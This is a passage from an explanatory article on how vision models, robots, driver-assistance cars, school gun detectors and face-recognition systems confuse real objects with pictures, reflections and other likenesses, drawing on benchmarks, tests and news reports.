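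For each model, Shinozaki and colleagues looked only at imitations whose original illusion the model had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 3 of the 21 imitations (14%), and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. The volunteers' most common answers were right for all of theirs. The models usually erred by saying that the circles or lines were really the same when they plainly differed.

The models had presumably picked up from their training data that the circles in this famous figure are equal, and repeated it. In effect, they mistook a likeness of an illusion for the illusion. They had the right answer available and could describe the difference between appearance and reality, so neither a lack of answer options nor a missing concept explains the failure. But the test used flat shapes and well-known figures, so the result may not extend to objects such as a toy dog, for which there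 is no famous wrong answer to repeat. Both models also date from 2024, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

### Closed and broken squares

In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a task that a network could not solve from local details. They filled each image with random black and white pixels and drew a square outline one pixel wide in the middle. In half the images the outline was complete, and in the other half one of its pixels had the wrong colour. They then took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on thousands of examples of each kind.

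The networks were more than 99% accurate on small images and no better than chance on larger ones. With 5,000 training images of each kind, ResNet-50 failed once the images were 61 pixels wide. With 40,000 of each kind, it did not fail until they were 209 pixels wide. The vision transformers failed at smaller sizes, 89 pixels wide or less. In a control task, three ResNets told a complete square from pure noise almost perfectly at every size.

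Peng and colleagues conclude that networks match local patterns and do not grasp the idea of a complete square. Their argument depends on syntactic distance, which compares the instructions for turning one image into another with the instructions for turning it back, and is zero if they are the same. Breaking the square and mending it both mean flipping one pixel, so the distance is zero. In their view, local cues then give no reliable basis for an answer.

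However, flipping the right set of pixels turns any black-and-white image into any other of the same size, and flipping them again reverses the change. By that rule, the distance between a complete square and pure noise is also zero, yet the networks had no trouble telling those apart. A simpler explanation is that one wrong pixel is hard to find in a large, noisy image. A short program that checked each pixel of the outline would classify every image correctly without representing a square as a shape.

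The experiment is therefore better evidence about small details than about concepts. It involves no likenesses, but small details can help tell a likeness from the real object. In a photograph of a printed cutout, a thin pale edge may be the only sign of cardboard.

### Reflections

Mirror images are a related test for newer models. A reflected cat looks like a cat but is not where it appears to be. Unlike a toy, the reflection is evidence that a real cat is nearby, so a model can correctly answer "there is a cat", but it would be wrong to count the reflection as another cat.

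*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on 4,595 questions about 546 photographs with mirrors or glass. One photograph contains five images of four cats, because one cat appears both directly and in a mirror. The models had to count the cat images, the actual cats, the reflections, and the cats that appear both ways.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the right answer, capped at 100% per question. The last column covers only the sets of questions in which a model got the number of visible images exactly right, and combines its accuracy on the remaining questions into a score out of 100.

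| | Visible images | Physical objects | Matching images to objects | Score after a correct first count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.1% | 27.4% | 33.9% | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.9% | 32.4% | 44.7% | 66.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 37.7% | 47.8% | 51.9 |

The models already made large errors when they only had to count what was visible, so much of the difference between them and people has nothing to do with mirrors. The last column is more relevant here because it shows that the models often failed to work out which images belonged to the same object, even when their first count was correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall, answered every question about a set of objects correctly in 13% of cases, compared with 96% for people.

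Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about a set of objects at once instead of one at a time. The share of sets it got entirely right rose from 7% to 24%. Increasing image resolution beyond 1,024 pixels in width or height had not improved this figure, so missing detail was probably not the main obstacle. The related questions may have helped by making it clear that images and objects should be counted separately. As with CLIP, how the questions were asked strongly affected how much of the model's information reached the answer.

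In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a marked object is visible directly, only as a reflection, or both, which requires no counting. A model got credit only if it answered three linked questions about the object correctly, which guessing would achieve 12% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 31% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 37%, while people scored between 85% and 92%. The images marked where the reflecting surfaces were, so a failure to notice the mirror can't explain the models' low scores.

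Some models can use a reflection. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri (2026) placed model-controlled agents in a simulated 3D world. Each agent had to use a mirror to discover a hidden feature of its own body, then choose the matching target. The models that succeeded were mainly the stronger ones. Weaker models often turned to the mirror but failed to get the information from it, or attributed the reflection to someone else.

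### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

General tests of perception help show how much of this difficulty is specific to likenesses. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, some in words alone and some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, basing each group on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

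The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text or symbols.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered only 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting, which fits the large errors in the mirror photographs.

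The gap between 97% and 66% comes at least partly from how the two teams chose their questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models could answer reliably, while Kelly and colleagues kept a question if a single model had failed on it once. Neither test estimates how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph or measures specifically whether it can tell an object from its likeness.

The consistency scores still matter for likenesses, because a model that correctly identifies a cardboard hawk in one photograph may get it wrong in the next, taken from a slightly different angle. A model used with a camera to guard hens has to be right all day, so its score on a single try would overstate its reliability.

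## What happens when a robot, car or alarm acts on a look-alike?

The difference between an object and its likeness matters most when a machine acts on what it detects. A robot picking up a bottle, for example, must be able to distinguish a real bottle from a likeness.

Robots and cars have both reacted to pictures as if they were the real thing. The evidence comes partly from controlled tests, most of them small, and partly from owners' videos, which show that a mistake can happen but not how often. In two well-known false alarms at American schools, software made a different kind of mistake and took ordinary objects for guns.

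### A robot and a picture of detergent

*PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest robot test. PointVLA is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most such models use ordinary colour images, but PointVLA also receives a point cloud, a set of 3D positions that a depth camera measures on the surfaces in front of it.

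The team made PointVLA by adding a small module to DexVLA, an existing image-only model. The part of DexVLA that produces movements has 32 blocks of layers. The team switched blocks off while a robot folded shirts and found that the first 11 were essential, but the robot could still fold shirts with up to five consecutive later blocks switched off. They fed the three-dimensional information into five of these less important blocks and left most of the model unchanged. DexVLA is a good comparison because it is nearly the same model without the depth information.

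The two-armed robot had to take laundry detergent off a moving conveyor belt and pack it in a box. For the test, the team replaced the detergent on the belt with a screen showing a photo of it. The screen was easy to recognise from the side, but from the camera above the belt the photo closely resembled real detergent. DexVLA and OpenVLA, another image-only model, both tried to pick up the pictured detergent, DexVLA repeatedly, but PointVLA did not reach for it.

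Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that PointVLA recognised that the space was empty. However, they were testing their own system, and they don't say how many trials they ran for this experiment. With real detergent, each model attempted the five-step packing task 11 times. PointVLA completed an average of 2.36 steps, DexVLA 1.72 and OpenVLA 0.36. OpenVLA failed to complete a single step in 8 attempts, so its behaviour with the picture is weak evidence.

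The account also doesn't mention a test with an empty belt. If DexVLA had reached towards the empty belt too, the picture would not have been the cause. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows that this is a realistic possibility. After a robot model had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, the researchers removed the bottle, and the model still made the grasping motion towards the bottle's usual place. It also made almost the same movements when they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters.

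*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes other robot models that close the gripper on nothing, move it to the destination and open it there, as if delivering the object. DexVLA instead kept returning to the screen, where the detergent was still visible after each failed attempt. A response to the picture explains this slightly better than a memorised routine does, but a memorised routine could also repeat.

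Another experiment by Li, Zhu and colleagues suggests that both explanations may be partly right. They trained robots to pick up bread from a 3-millimetre layer of foam, then raised the bread on a 52-millimetre layer. The image-only models detected the bread but pushed down towards the height they had learned in training. PointVLA adjusted its grip and picked the bread up. Depth information evidently helped it respond to where the bread was.

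Nobody appears to have repeated the picture test independently. The test shows that an image-only robot can try to grasp something that isn't there, plausibly because of the picture. It doesn't show how often this would happen or whether newer image-only models would do the same.

### Cars that brake for pictures

The evidence about cars is better, because researchers have tested commercial products that they did not build. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) covers two driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X. Such systems warn the driver of hazards or take over part of the driving. The researchers showed them "phantoms", their term for images of people, vehicles or road signs projected onto a surface or displayed on a screen.

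In one test on a closed road, a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 miles per hour automatically braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, slowing to 14. In another, a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an on-screen advertisement, and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye device issued false notifications in response to projected road signs. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports that projected images could also make a car veer into the oncoming lane.

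The Tesla that braked for the picture of a pedestrian had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Neither should have detected a solid body on the road, so the car braked despite information that contradicted the cameras. Nassi and colleagues think this was probably a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car responds to what the cameras detect even when no other sensor confirms it. They had no access to Tesla's reasoning, but the policy would make sense. Ignoring a real pedestrian is far worse than slowing down for a picture of one, though sudden braking in traffic is also dangerous.

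The Tesla result suggests that depth information prevents the mistake only if depth readings can override the camera, and a carmaker may have good reasons not to allow that. Depth information may therefore not be as simple a remedy as the detergent test makes it seem.

Nassi and colleagues blame the way object detectors are trained. The detectors learn from real objects and never have to tell them from fakes. The team trained a separate model that could tell phantoms from real signs using camera images alone. The images therefore contained evidence that the objects were fake, much as CLIP's embeddings contained more information about likenesses than its answers to written descriptions suggested. The team reported the problem to Tesla and Mobileye in emails sent over more than five months.

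*PHANTOM* (2025) later found the same weakness in several other object detectors, which detected vehicles where there was only a flat picture drawn to look solid from the right viewpoint. Heat maps of one detector, YOLOv5, showed that it responded mainly to the pictured wheels and rear edges. Baker and colleagues found something similar in older classifiers, which recognised silhouettes by pieces of their contours. *Ghost Attack* (2026) argues that face-recognition systems have a similar problem with flat images.

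### Signs on billboards and trucks

Drivers have also come across such pictures by accident. Futurism reports that Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road, where he eventually noticed a billboard with a large picture of a stop sign. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the sign was pictured next to a police officer who would have been 20 feet tall.

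Weedman's report is an anecdote, but a fairly convincing one, because the car braked each time it passed the billboard. It also closely matches the controlled test with the stop sign on a screen. However, nobody covered the billboard to see whether the braking stopped.

Business Insider collected more reports from Tesla owners in a 2021 article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. One car reacted to traffic lights that a truck was carrying. Another began to slow down for a Burger King sign, apparently mistaking it for a stop sign. Others mistook the sun for a red light.

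Only the billboard showed a picture of the object the car reported. The Burger King sign and the sun were different objects that resembled the reported ones in colour or shape, and a more accurate detector might have distinguished them. The lights on the truck were real traffic lights, so testing whether they were solid or genuine would not have helped, and the car needed to recognise them as cargo.

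Context matters for the billboard too. A real stop sign is also a flat surface with a word on it, so flatness doesn't distinguish the picture from the real thing, as it would with a pedestrian. A driver ignores the pictured sign because it is part of an advertisement, beside a giant policeman. Critics say classifiers don't use context this way, and in this case they seem right.

### The painted wall

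A likeness can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, put a foam wall across a road, painted to look like the road and sky behind it. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reports that his Tesla drove through it at 40 miles per hour. George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*, describes the comparison vehicle, a Lexus from the company Luminar, which had lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and stopped before the wall.

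The "better safe than sorry" policy doesn't help here. It makes a car brake when the camera reports an obstacle, but the painting showed an open road, so the camera reported none.

*Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* (Hawkins, 2025) examines the many objections to the video. The most serious was that Autopilot had been off. Rober then released more footage showing that it was on a few seconds before the crash. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* adds that Autopilot switched off a fraction of a second before the impact, when it was too late to stop. American safety investigators had already seen this in 16 earlier crashes. According to Hawkins, they found no evidence of bad intent, and Tesla still counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the previous five seconds.

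Other objections are harder to dismiss. Autopilot came on at 39 miles per hour in the published video and at 42 in the extra footage, so there was probably more than one take, and viewers can't know whether the car stopped in any of the others. The lidar maker Luminar supplied the Lexus and promoted the video on its website, although Rober said he received no payment. The neat cartoon-shaped hole suggests that someone had cut the wall in advance, expecting the Tesla to go through. The two cars also differed in much more than their sensors, so the test can't show that lidar alone made the difference.

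Some critics said Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which still required driver supervision. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, tested it a week later on a closed course. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports that the older of Paul's two cars failed every time and the newer one stopped every time. Neither car used lidar or radar.

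| Tester | Car | System | Main sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Autopilot | cameras | drove through the wall |
| Rober | Lexus test car | Luminar's lidar-based system | lidar | stopped |
| Paul | Tesla Model Y, older computer | Full Self-Driving 12.5 | cameras | driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Tesla Cybertruck, newer computer | Full Self-Driving 13 | cameras | stopped in every run |

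Paul's test is more useful, because he repeated each run and showed that Rober's result was not limited to Autopilot. It also shows that cameras can be enough to detect a painted wall. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software that could process video at full resolution, and the test can't separate the effects of these changes. Dnistran doesn't say how many runs there were, and one wall on one course is a small sample. All four results date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current cars would do.

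### A snack bag and a clarinet

Several companies sell software that searches school security video for guns. When it finds a possible gun, a person checks the image before the alert goes out. In late 2025, two such systems raised false alarms that became national news, one over a bag of Doritos and the other over a clarinet. Neither object had been made to look like a weapon.

The first case occurred in October at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The Baltimore Banner reports that Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. The school system uses Omnilert software to search images from 7,000 cameras, and the software flagged the Doritos bag as a possible gun. Omnilert's reviewers then looked at the image, decided it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand, and sent it to the school system with a short video.

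The school system later published a timeline, which The Baltimore Banner reproduced:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: The school system's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police.
- 7:23 p.m.: Police arrived.

The school system initially said that the principal had not known about the cancellation. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag. Omnilert's reviewers had confirmed the software's false alarm, but other people had corrected the mistake 17 minutes before the police arrived. Either better software or a phone call between two offices would have prevented the search.

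Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, whom police had shown the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released it, citing privacy, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The school system decided to remind staff of the procedures in their annual training.

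The clarinet case followed on 9 December at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, which uses a system from the company ZeroEyes. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that police heard about a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown. An officer was searching the classrooms when dispatchers told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student and the clarinet in the band room.

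The student had come to a themed dress-up day as a military character from a Christmas film, and News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds that he was wearing a tactical vest. Trained employees at ZeroEyes headquarters check possible guns flagged by the software, and they had passed this one on. The software looks for objects that resemble weapons, so the costume may have influenced only the employees, but it still made the mistake more likely. Knowing that students were in costume and that the school had a band would have corrected it. Someone at the school would know both facts, but a reviewer elsewhere might not.

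ZeroEyes did not accept that it had made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said it had been better to send the police than not to, and the school superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. The principal wrote to families, asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student told police that he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

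Both companies defended their alerts by saying that the object looked like a gun, but the police and the students needed to know whether there was a gun in the school. Toy guns make the difference clear. The head of school security in nearby Charles County, which also uses Omnilert, told The Baltimore Banner that his district had had no false positives, yet he also described contacting parents when the students in an alert turned out to have been playing with toy weapons. He apparently counts a toy gun as a correct detection, as it would be under ImageNet's labels.

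ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That number doesn't show how often an alert means there is a real gun unless we also know how many false alarms there were and how the company counts toy guns.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but they have reasons to pass on doubtful alerts. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that people will lean towards "weapon" if a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter. Alaimo said that his customers, school and police officials, want an alert even when there is some doubt. Amanda Klinger, who works in school safety, warned that repeated false alarms could make people stop taking alerts seriously. The two cases can't show how well review works overall, because false alerts that reviewers stop don't make the news.

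Detectors also miss real threats. A system at a Nashville high school failed to detect the gun of a student who killed a classmate in January 2025, because he was too far from the cameras. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about Marines who got past a sensor trained to detect them, one pair by somersaulting and another by creeping along under a cardboard box. The details come from one person's account, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, so the story is anecdotal.

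## Why is the difference hard to learn, and what information reveals it?

An image classifier may mistake a likeness for the real thing because its training didn't require it to tell them apart, or because the image doesn't show the difference. Better labels and examples can help in the first case, but if the image doesn't show the difference, the classifier needs other information, such as a second view, a measured distance or some knowledge of the place.

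### Labels that reward the mistake

ImageNet's labels give a network almost no training signal for separating animals from their likenesses. *Bugs in the Data*, for which biologists checked 13,450 of ImageNet's wild-animal photographs, found that 1.4% showed a toy, sculpture, illustration or other artificial animal. The share was 3.7% for marine invertebrates, 2.0% for mammals and 0.4% for birds, or about 11 of 2,850 bird photographs.

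Correcting the labels of these few likenesses would not change much by itself. If the 11 or so artificial birds had their own label, a network that did not distinguish them from real birds would lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on birds. That loss would be easy to overlook, because the biologists also found that 7% of the bird photographs showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. A network needs many more likenesses in its training data, as well as separate labels for them.

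### Shortcuts

Even with good labels, a network may learn a different rule from the one its builders intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Shortcuts tend to go unnoticed in standard tests because researchers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so a misleading pattern in the training images also appears in the test images.

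They demonstrated this with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could have sorted these pictures correctly by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. A small network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

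Most people would have classified by shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have ruled out the position rule.

The same thing happens with real data. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions. Animals do this too. Geirhos and co-authors repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, but rats have poor colour vision, and these were using the smell of the paint.

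Suppose a network trains on photographs of cups, living hawks and living geese. "Has a hawk's outline", "has a hawk's feathers" and "is a living hawk" are three different rules, but they give the same answer for every photograph. Ten million more photographs of living hawks would not change this. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as a correctly labelled photograph of a cardboard hawk, can help distinguish them. This is why Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone will remove shortcuts.

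Adding cardboard hawks to the training set can also create a new shortcut. If every cardboard hawk is indoors and every living one is outdoors, the network can classify them all correctly by detecting walls.

### What a single image leaves out

A camera records the direction light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. In the standard camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears *f* × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both X and Z leaves that position unchanged. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 50-centimetre hawk 20 metres away is 25 pixels long in the image, and so is a 5-centimetre model 2 metres away.

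A good enough print, in the right light, could send the camera the same pattern of light as a living bird. If the two photographs are identical, a program that receives only the photograph must give the same answer for each, so training cannot make it right about both.

Few likenesses are that good, and most leave visible traces. These traces are presumably why the direction in CLIP's embeddings separated likenesses from real objects better than written descriptions alone did. But they are often small. With this camera, the cut edge of a card 1 millimetre thick covers at most half a pixel at 2 metres, so it may disappear long before the hawk shape does.

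### What movement adds

If the camera moves sideways, nearby things shift more in the image than distant ones. This effect is called parallax. For a camera that moves a distance B without turning, the shift of a point at distance Z is:

shift = *f* × B / Z

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, use the same formula to convert distances into shifts between the two lenses of a stereo camera. Suppose that the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the camera moves 10 centimetres, and a hawk facing it has a beak 5 centimetres nearer than its body:

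| Object | Shift of the body | Shift of the beak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk with its body at 2 m | 50.00 pixels | 51.28 pixels | 1.28 pixels |
| Hawk with its body at 20 m | 5.000 pixels | 5.013 pixels | 0.013 pixels |
| Flat cutout at 2 m, facing the camera | 50.00 pixels | 50.00 pixels | 0 |

A program that can measure shifts to within a pixel has some chance of telling the bird from the card at 2 metres, but none at 20. The difference in shift is roughly *f* × B × (depth of the object) / Z², so ten times the distance makes it about a hundred times smaller. To get a difference of 1.28 pixels at 20 metres, the camera would have to move about 10 metres. A living hawk might well move in the meantime, which would spoil the comparison unless two cameras took the pictures simultaneously.

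The difference is zero only if the cutout faces the camera squarely. Tilting the card to bring the beak 5 centimetres nearer makes the beak shift 1.28 pixels more than the body, just as on the living bird. The card's flatness still shows in the pattern of shifts across it. Yao and colleagues point out that a flat surface remains flat when each point's depth is replaced by its shift, so the shifts change at a steady rate across the card. Any three points fit such a pattern, so a program has to compare at least four.

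Parallax can also reveal a small model at distances where it can't reveal flatness. The 50-centimetre hawk at 20 metres and the 5-centimetre model at 2 metres look equally long in one image, but the hawk shifts by 5 pixels between views and the model by 50. These shifts give the distance of each, and therefore its size.

### Depth estimates and flat pictures

Yao and colleagues tested how well existing programs recover depth from scenes that contain a convincing flat picture. They used a stereo camera to photograph 72 real scenes, which included printed pictures, paintings on walls and floors, and videos on screens. A second camera measured the true distances with laser light. The table gives each method's average error in pixels of shift, and the share of pixels with an error of more than five pixels.

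| Method | Input | Average error | Off by more than 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthAnything V2 | one image | 5.81 | 30.6% |
| DepthPro, rescaled using the true depths | one image | 4.36 | 24.7% |
| DUSt3R | several views | 6.74 | 36.6% |
| VGGT | several views | 6.16 | 37.2% |
| RAFT-Stereo | two views | 1.62 | 3.0% |
| Selective-RAFT | two views | 1.58 | 2.6% |

The single-image methods estimate depth from features such as perspective and shading, which a good picture reproduces. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) reports the same weakness on 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors. RAFT-Stereo and Selective-RAFT measure parallax by matching points between two views, and they were rarely far off. According to Yao and colleagues, the models had extra training on illusion images, so methods without it might do worse.

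DUSt3R and VGGT can compare views, but they did no better than the single-image methods. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards what a scene looks like in one image. A second view helps only if the network gives it enough weight. Similarly, the Tesla's radar did not stop the car from braking for a projected pedestrian.

Even the best average error is larger than the 1.28 pixels in the hawk example, so the beak alone may not be enough at 2 metres. The rest of the bird would help, because a tail 20 centimetres behind the body shifts about 4.5 pixels less than the body does.

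Mirrors are a harder case, because a reflection shifts between views exactly as a real object behind the glass would. Glass and shiny surfaces also make points hard to match between views. On a separate set of photographs with many such surfaces, RAFT-Stereo was off by more than two pixels on 68% of the transparent areas and 13% of the rest.

### What the setting adds

Knowing where a photograph was taken can be more informative than a good visual cue. Suppose a photograph shows a hawk shape with a pale line along its outline that might be the edge of a card. If such a line appears in 60% of photographs of cutouts and, because of the lighting, in 3% of photographs of live hawks, it is 20 times as likely in a photograph of a cutout as in one of a live hawk.

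Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a cue on the odds that the hawk is alive:

odds after the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue if alive / chance of the cue if a cutout)

The fraction here is 3/60, or 1/20. Perhaps 99 in 100 hawk-shaped things over farmland are live hawks, compared with perhaps 1 in 100 in kitchens. The table applies the same cue to 10,000 hawk-shaped things in each place.

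| | Over farmland | In kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Live hawks | 9,900 | 100 |
| Live hawks with a pale line | 297 | 3 |
| Cutouts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Cutouts with a pale line | 60 | 5,940 |
| Chance that a hawk with a pale line is alive | about 83% | about 0.05% |

The pale line divides the odds of a live hawk by 20, while moving from the farmland to the kitchen divides them by 9,801. Over farmland, someone who sees the line should still bet on a live hawk. In the kitchen, the setting alone reduces the chance to 1%.

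The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the line is equally informative in both places. But it explains how people in the kitchen can be so sure about the hawk without looking at it closely.

Only 0.4% of ImageNet's bird photographs show likenesses, so a network that learned its odds from them would start with the wrong odds. Even after detecting a pale line, it would assign a 93% probability that the bird was alive, wherever the photograph came from.

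Three of the kitchen hawks with a pale line are alive, and a program that always went with the odds would miss them all. At those odds, raising an alarm is worthwhile only if missing a live hawk is more than 1,980 times as bad as a false alarm.

### A face on the side of a bus

Face recognition has long had to deal with likenesses, sometimes by accident. In November 2018, a camera system that catches jaywalkers in the Chinese city of Ningbo identified Dong Mingzhu, the chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, as an offender. Tang (2018) reports that the system had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus. According to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, the bus was moving, and Dong's face appeared on a huge street screen that shows offenders.

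Engadget (2018) reports that the system also displayed her government ID and her name, with the surname wrong. The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system to "reduce the false recognition rate", but it was unclear what they had changed. The phrase doesn't describe the problem well, because the system had recognised the right face. A more accurate face matcher would have identified Dong with even higher confidence, so the system needed a check that a person was there.

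Nobody was trying to deceive the cameras in Ningbo. When someone does try, by showing a biometric system a photograph or a mask in place of the live person, security specialists call it a presentation attack. An international standard defines two error rates for programs that detect such attacks:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the program accepts as genuine.
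- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the program flags as attacks.

A program typically gives each image a score for how likely it is to be an attack, and flags images above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers BPCER and raises APCER. A single error rate is therefore not enough to judge a program, since one that flags every image has an APCER of zero.

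The rates also don't measure how often an alarm is right. As with the hawk in the kitchen, Bayes' rule makes that depend on how common attacks are. Suppose both rates are 1%. If 1 in 100 attempts is an attack, 10,000 attempts produce 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If 1 in 10,000 is an attack, only about one alarm in a hundred is correct.

### Tests of attack detection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 programs of this kind from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and videos and 21,000 genuine ones (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The programs received ordinary colour pictures, without depth or infrared information, and could not prompt the person to do anything.

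Photographs on paper or a screen were among the easier likenesses to detect. With thresholds set so that each program flagged 1% of genuine images, four programs caught all 1,417 of these attacks. But the edge of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it were usually visible. When the same images were cropped to exclude them, every program made more errors. The best missed only 0.5% of the attacks from the face alone, while one that had previously missed none missed 2.8%. The programs had evidently been using context to judge whether a face was real, which critics say classifiers fail to do.

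Other attacks were much harder to detect. NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well. For one unnamed type, the best program missed 13% of attacks at the same threshold. To miss only 1% of them, the best program would have had to reject 20% of genuine people. Ngan and colleagues conclude that only a small percentage of the programs had notable detection abilities. A program that detects one kind of likeness well evidently won't necessarily detect another kind well.

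Video helped some programs but not others. In a comparison of stills and videos from the same sessions, one program that missed at most 1% of attacks wrongly flagged 19% of genuine stills but only 2% of genuine videos. Another missed 1% of attacks in stills and 4% in videos. The comparison included only 79 attacks, so each missed attack changes the rate by more than a percentage point. Combining programs helped more reliably, since adding the scores of four good programs gave better results than the best single program for every type of impersonation.

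The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested complete systems with live volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a test with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Six of the 21 systems were active, meaning that the user had to do something, and 15 were passive. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median miss rate for attacks that used screens or printouts was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them.

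Active systems rejected genuine users more often. The median active system accepted 85% of them, and the worst accepted 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people, so a system can be secure and still reject many genuine users.

A follow-up test covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That system missed 1.7% of attacks, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack but flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. The test measured whole systems used by live people, so its results are not directly comparable with NIST's, but they show that good performance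 is possible, though still uncommon.

### Which remedy helps with which likeness

No single remedy covers every kind of likeness. The table applies the reasoning above to three kinds of false hawk.

| Remedy | Flat cutout | Small toy | Life-size statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for likenesses | works if the image shows a trace of the card | works if the material or detail is visible | works if the material or detail is visible |
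| Depth sensor | shows that it is flat | shows its true size | shows nothing unusual |
| Two or more views | show that it is flat, at close range | show its true size | show nothing unusual |
| Longer observation | shows that it never moves by itself | shows that it never moves by itself | shows that it never moves by itself |
| Knowledge of the setting | changes the odds | changes the odds | changes the odds |

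Labels are probably the cheapest improvement, because they need no new equipment and annotators have already added them to a large collection, as in *The Open Images Dataset V4*. A network that has already learned from many images may need few labels. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* calculated its direction from 830 labelled pictures. But labels can only teach a network to use what is in the image, and the network may still learn shortcuts unless someone matches the backgrounds of objects and likenesses.

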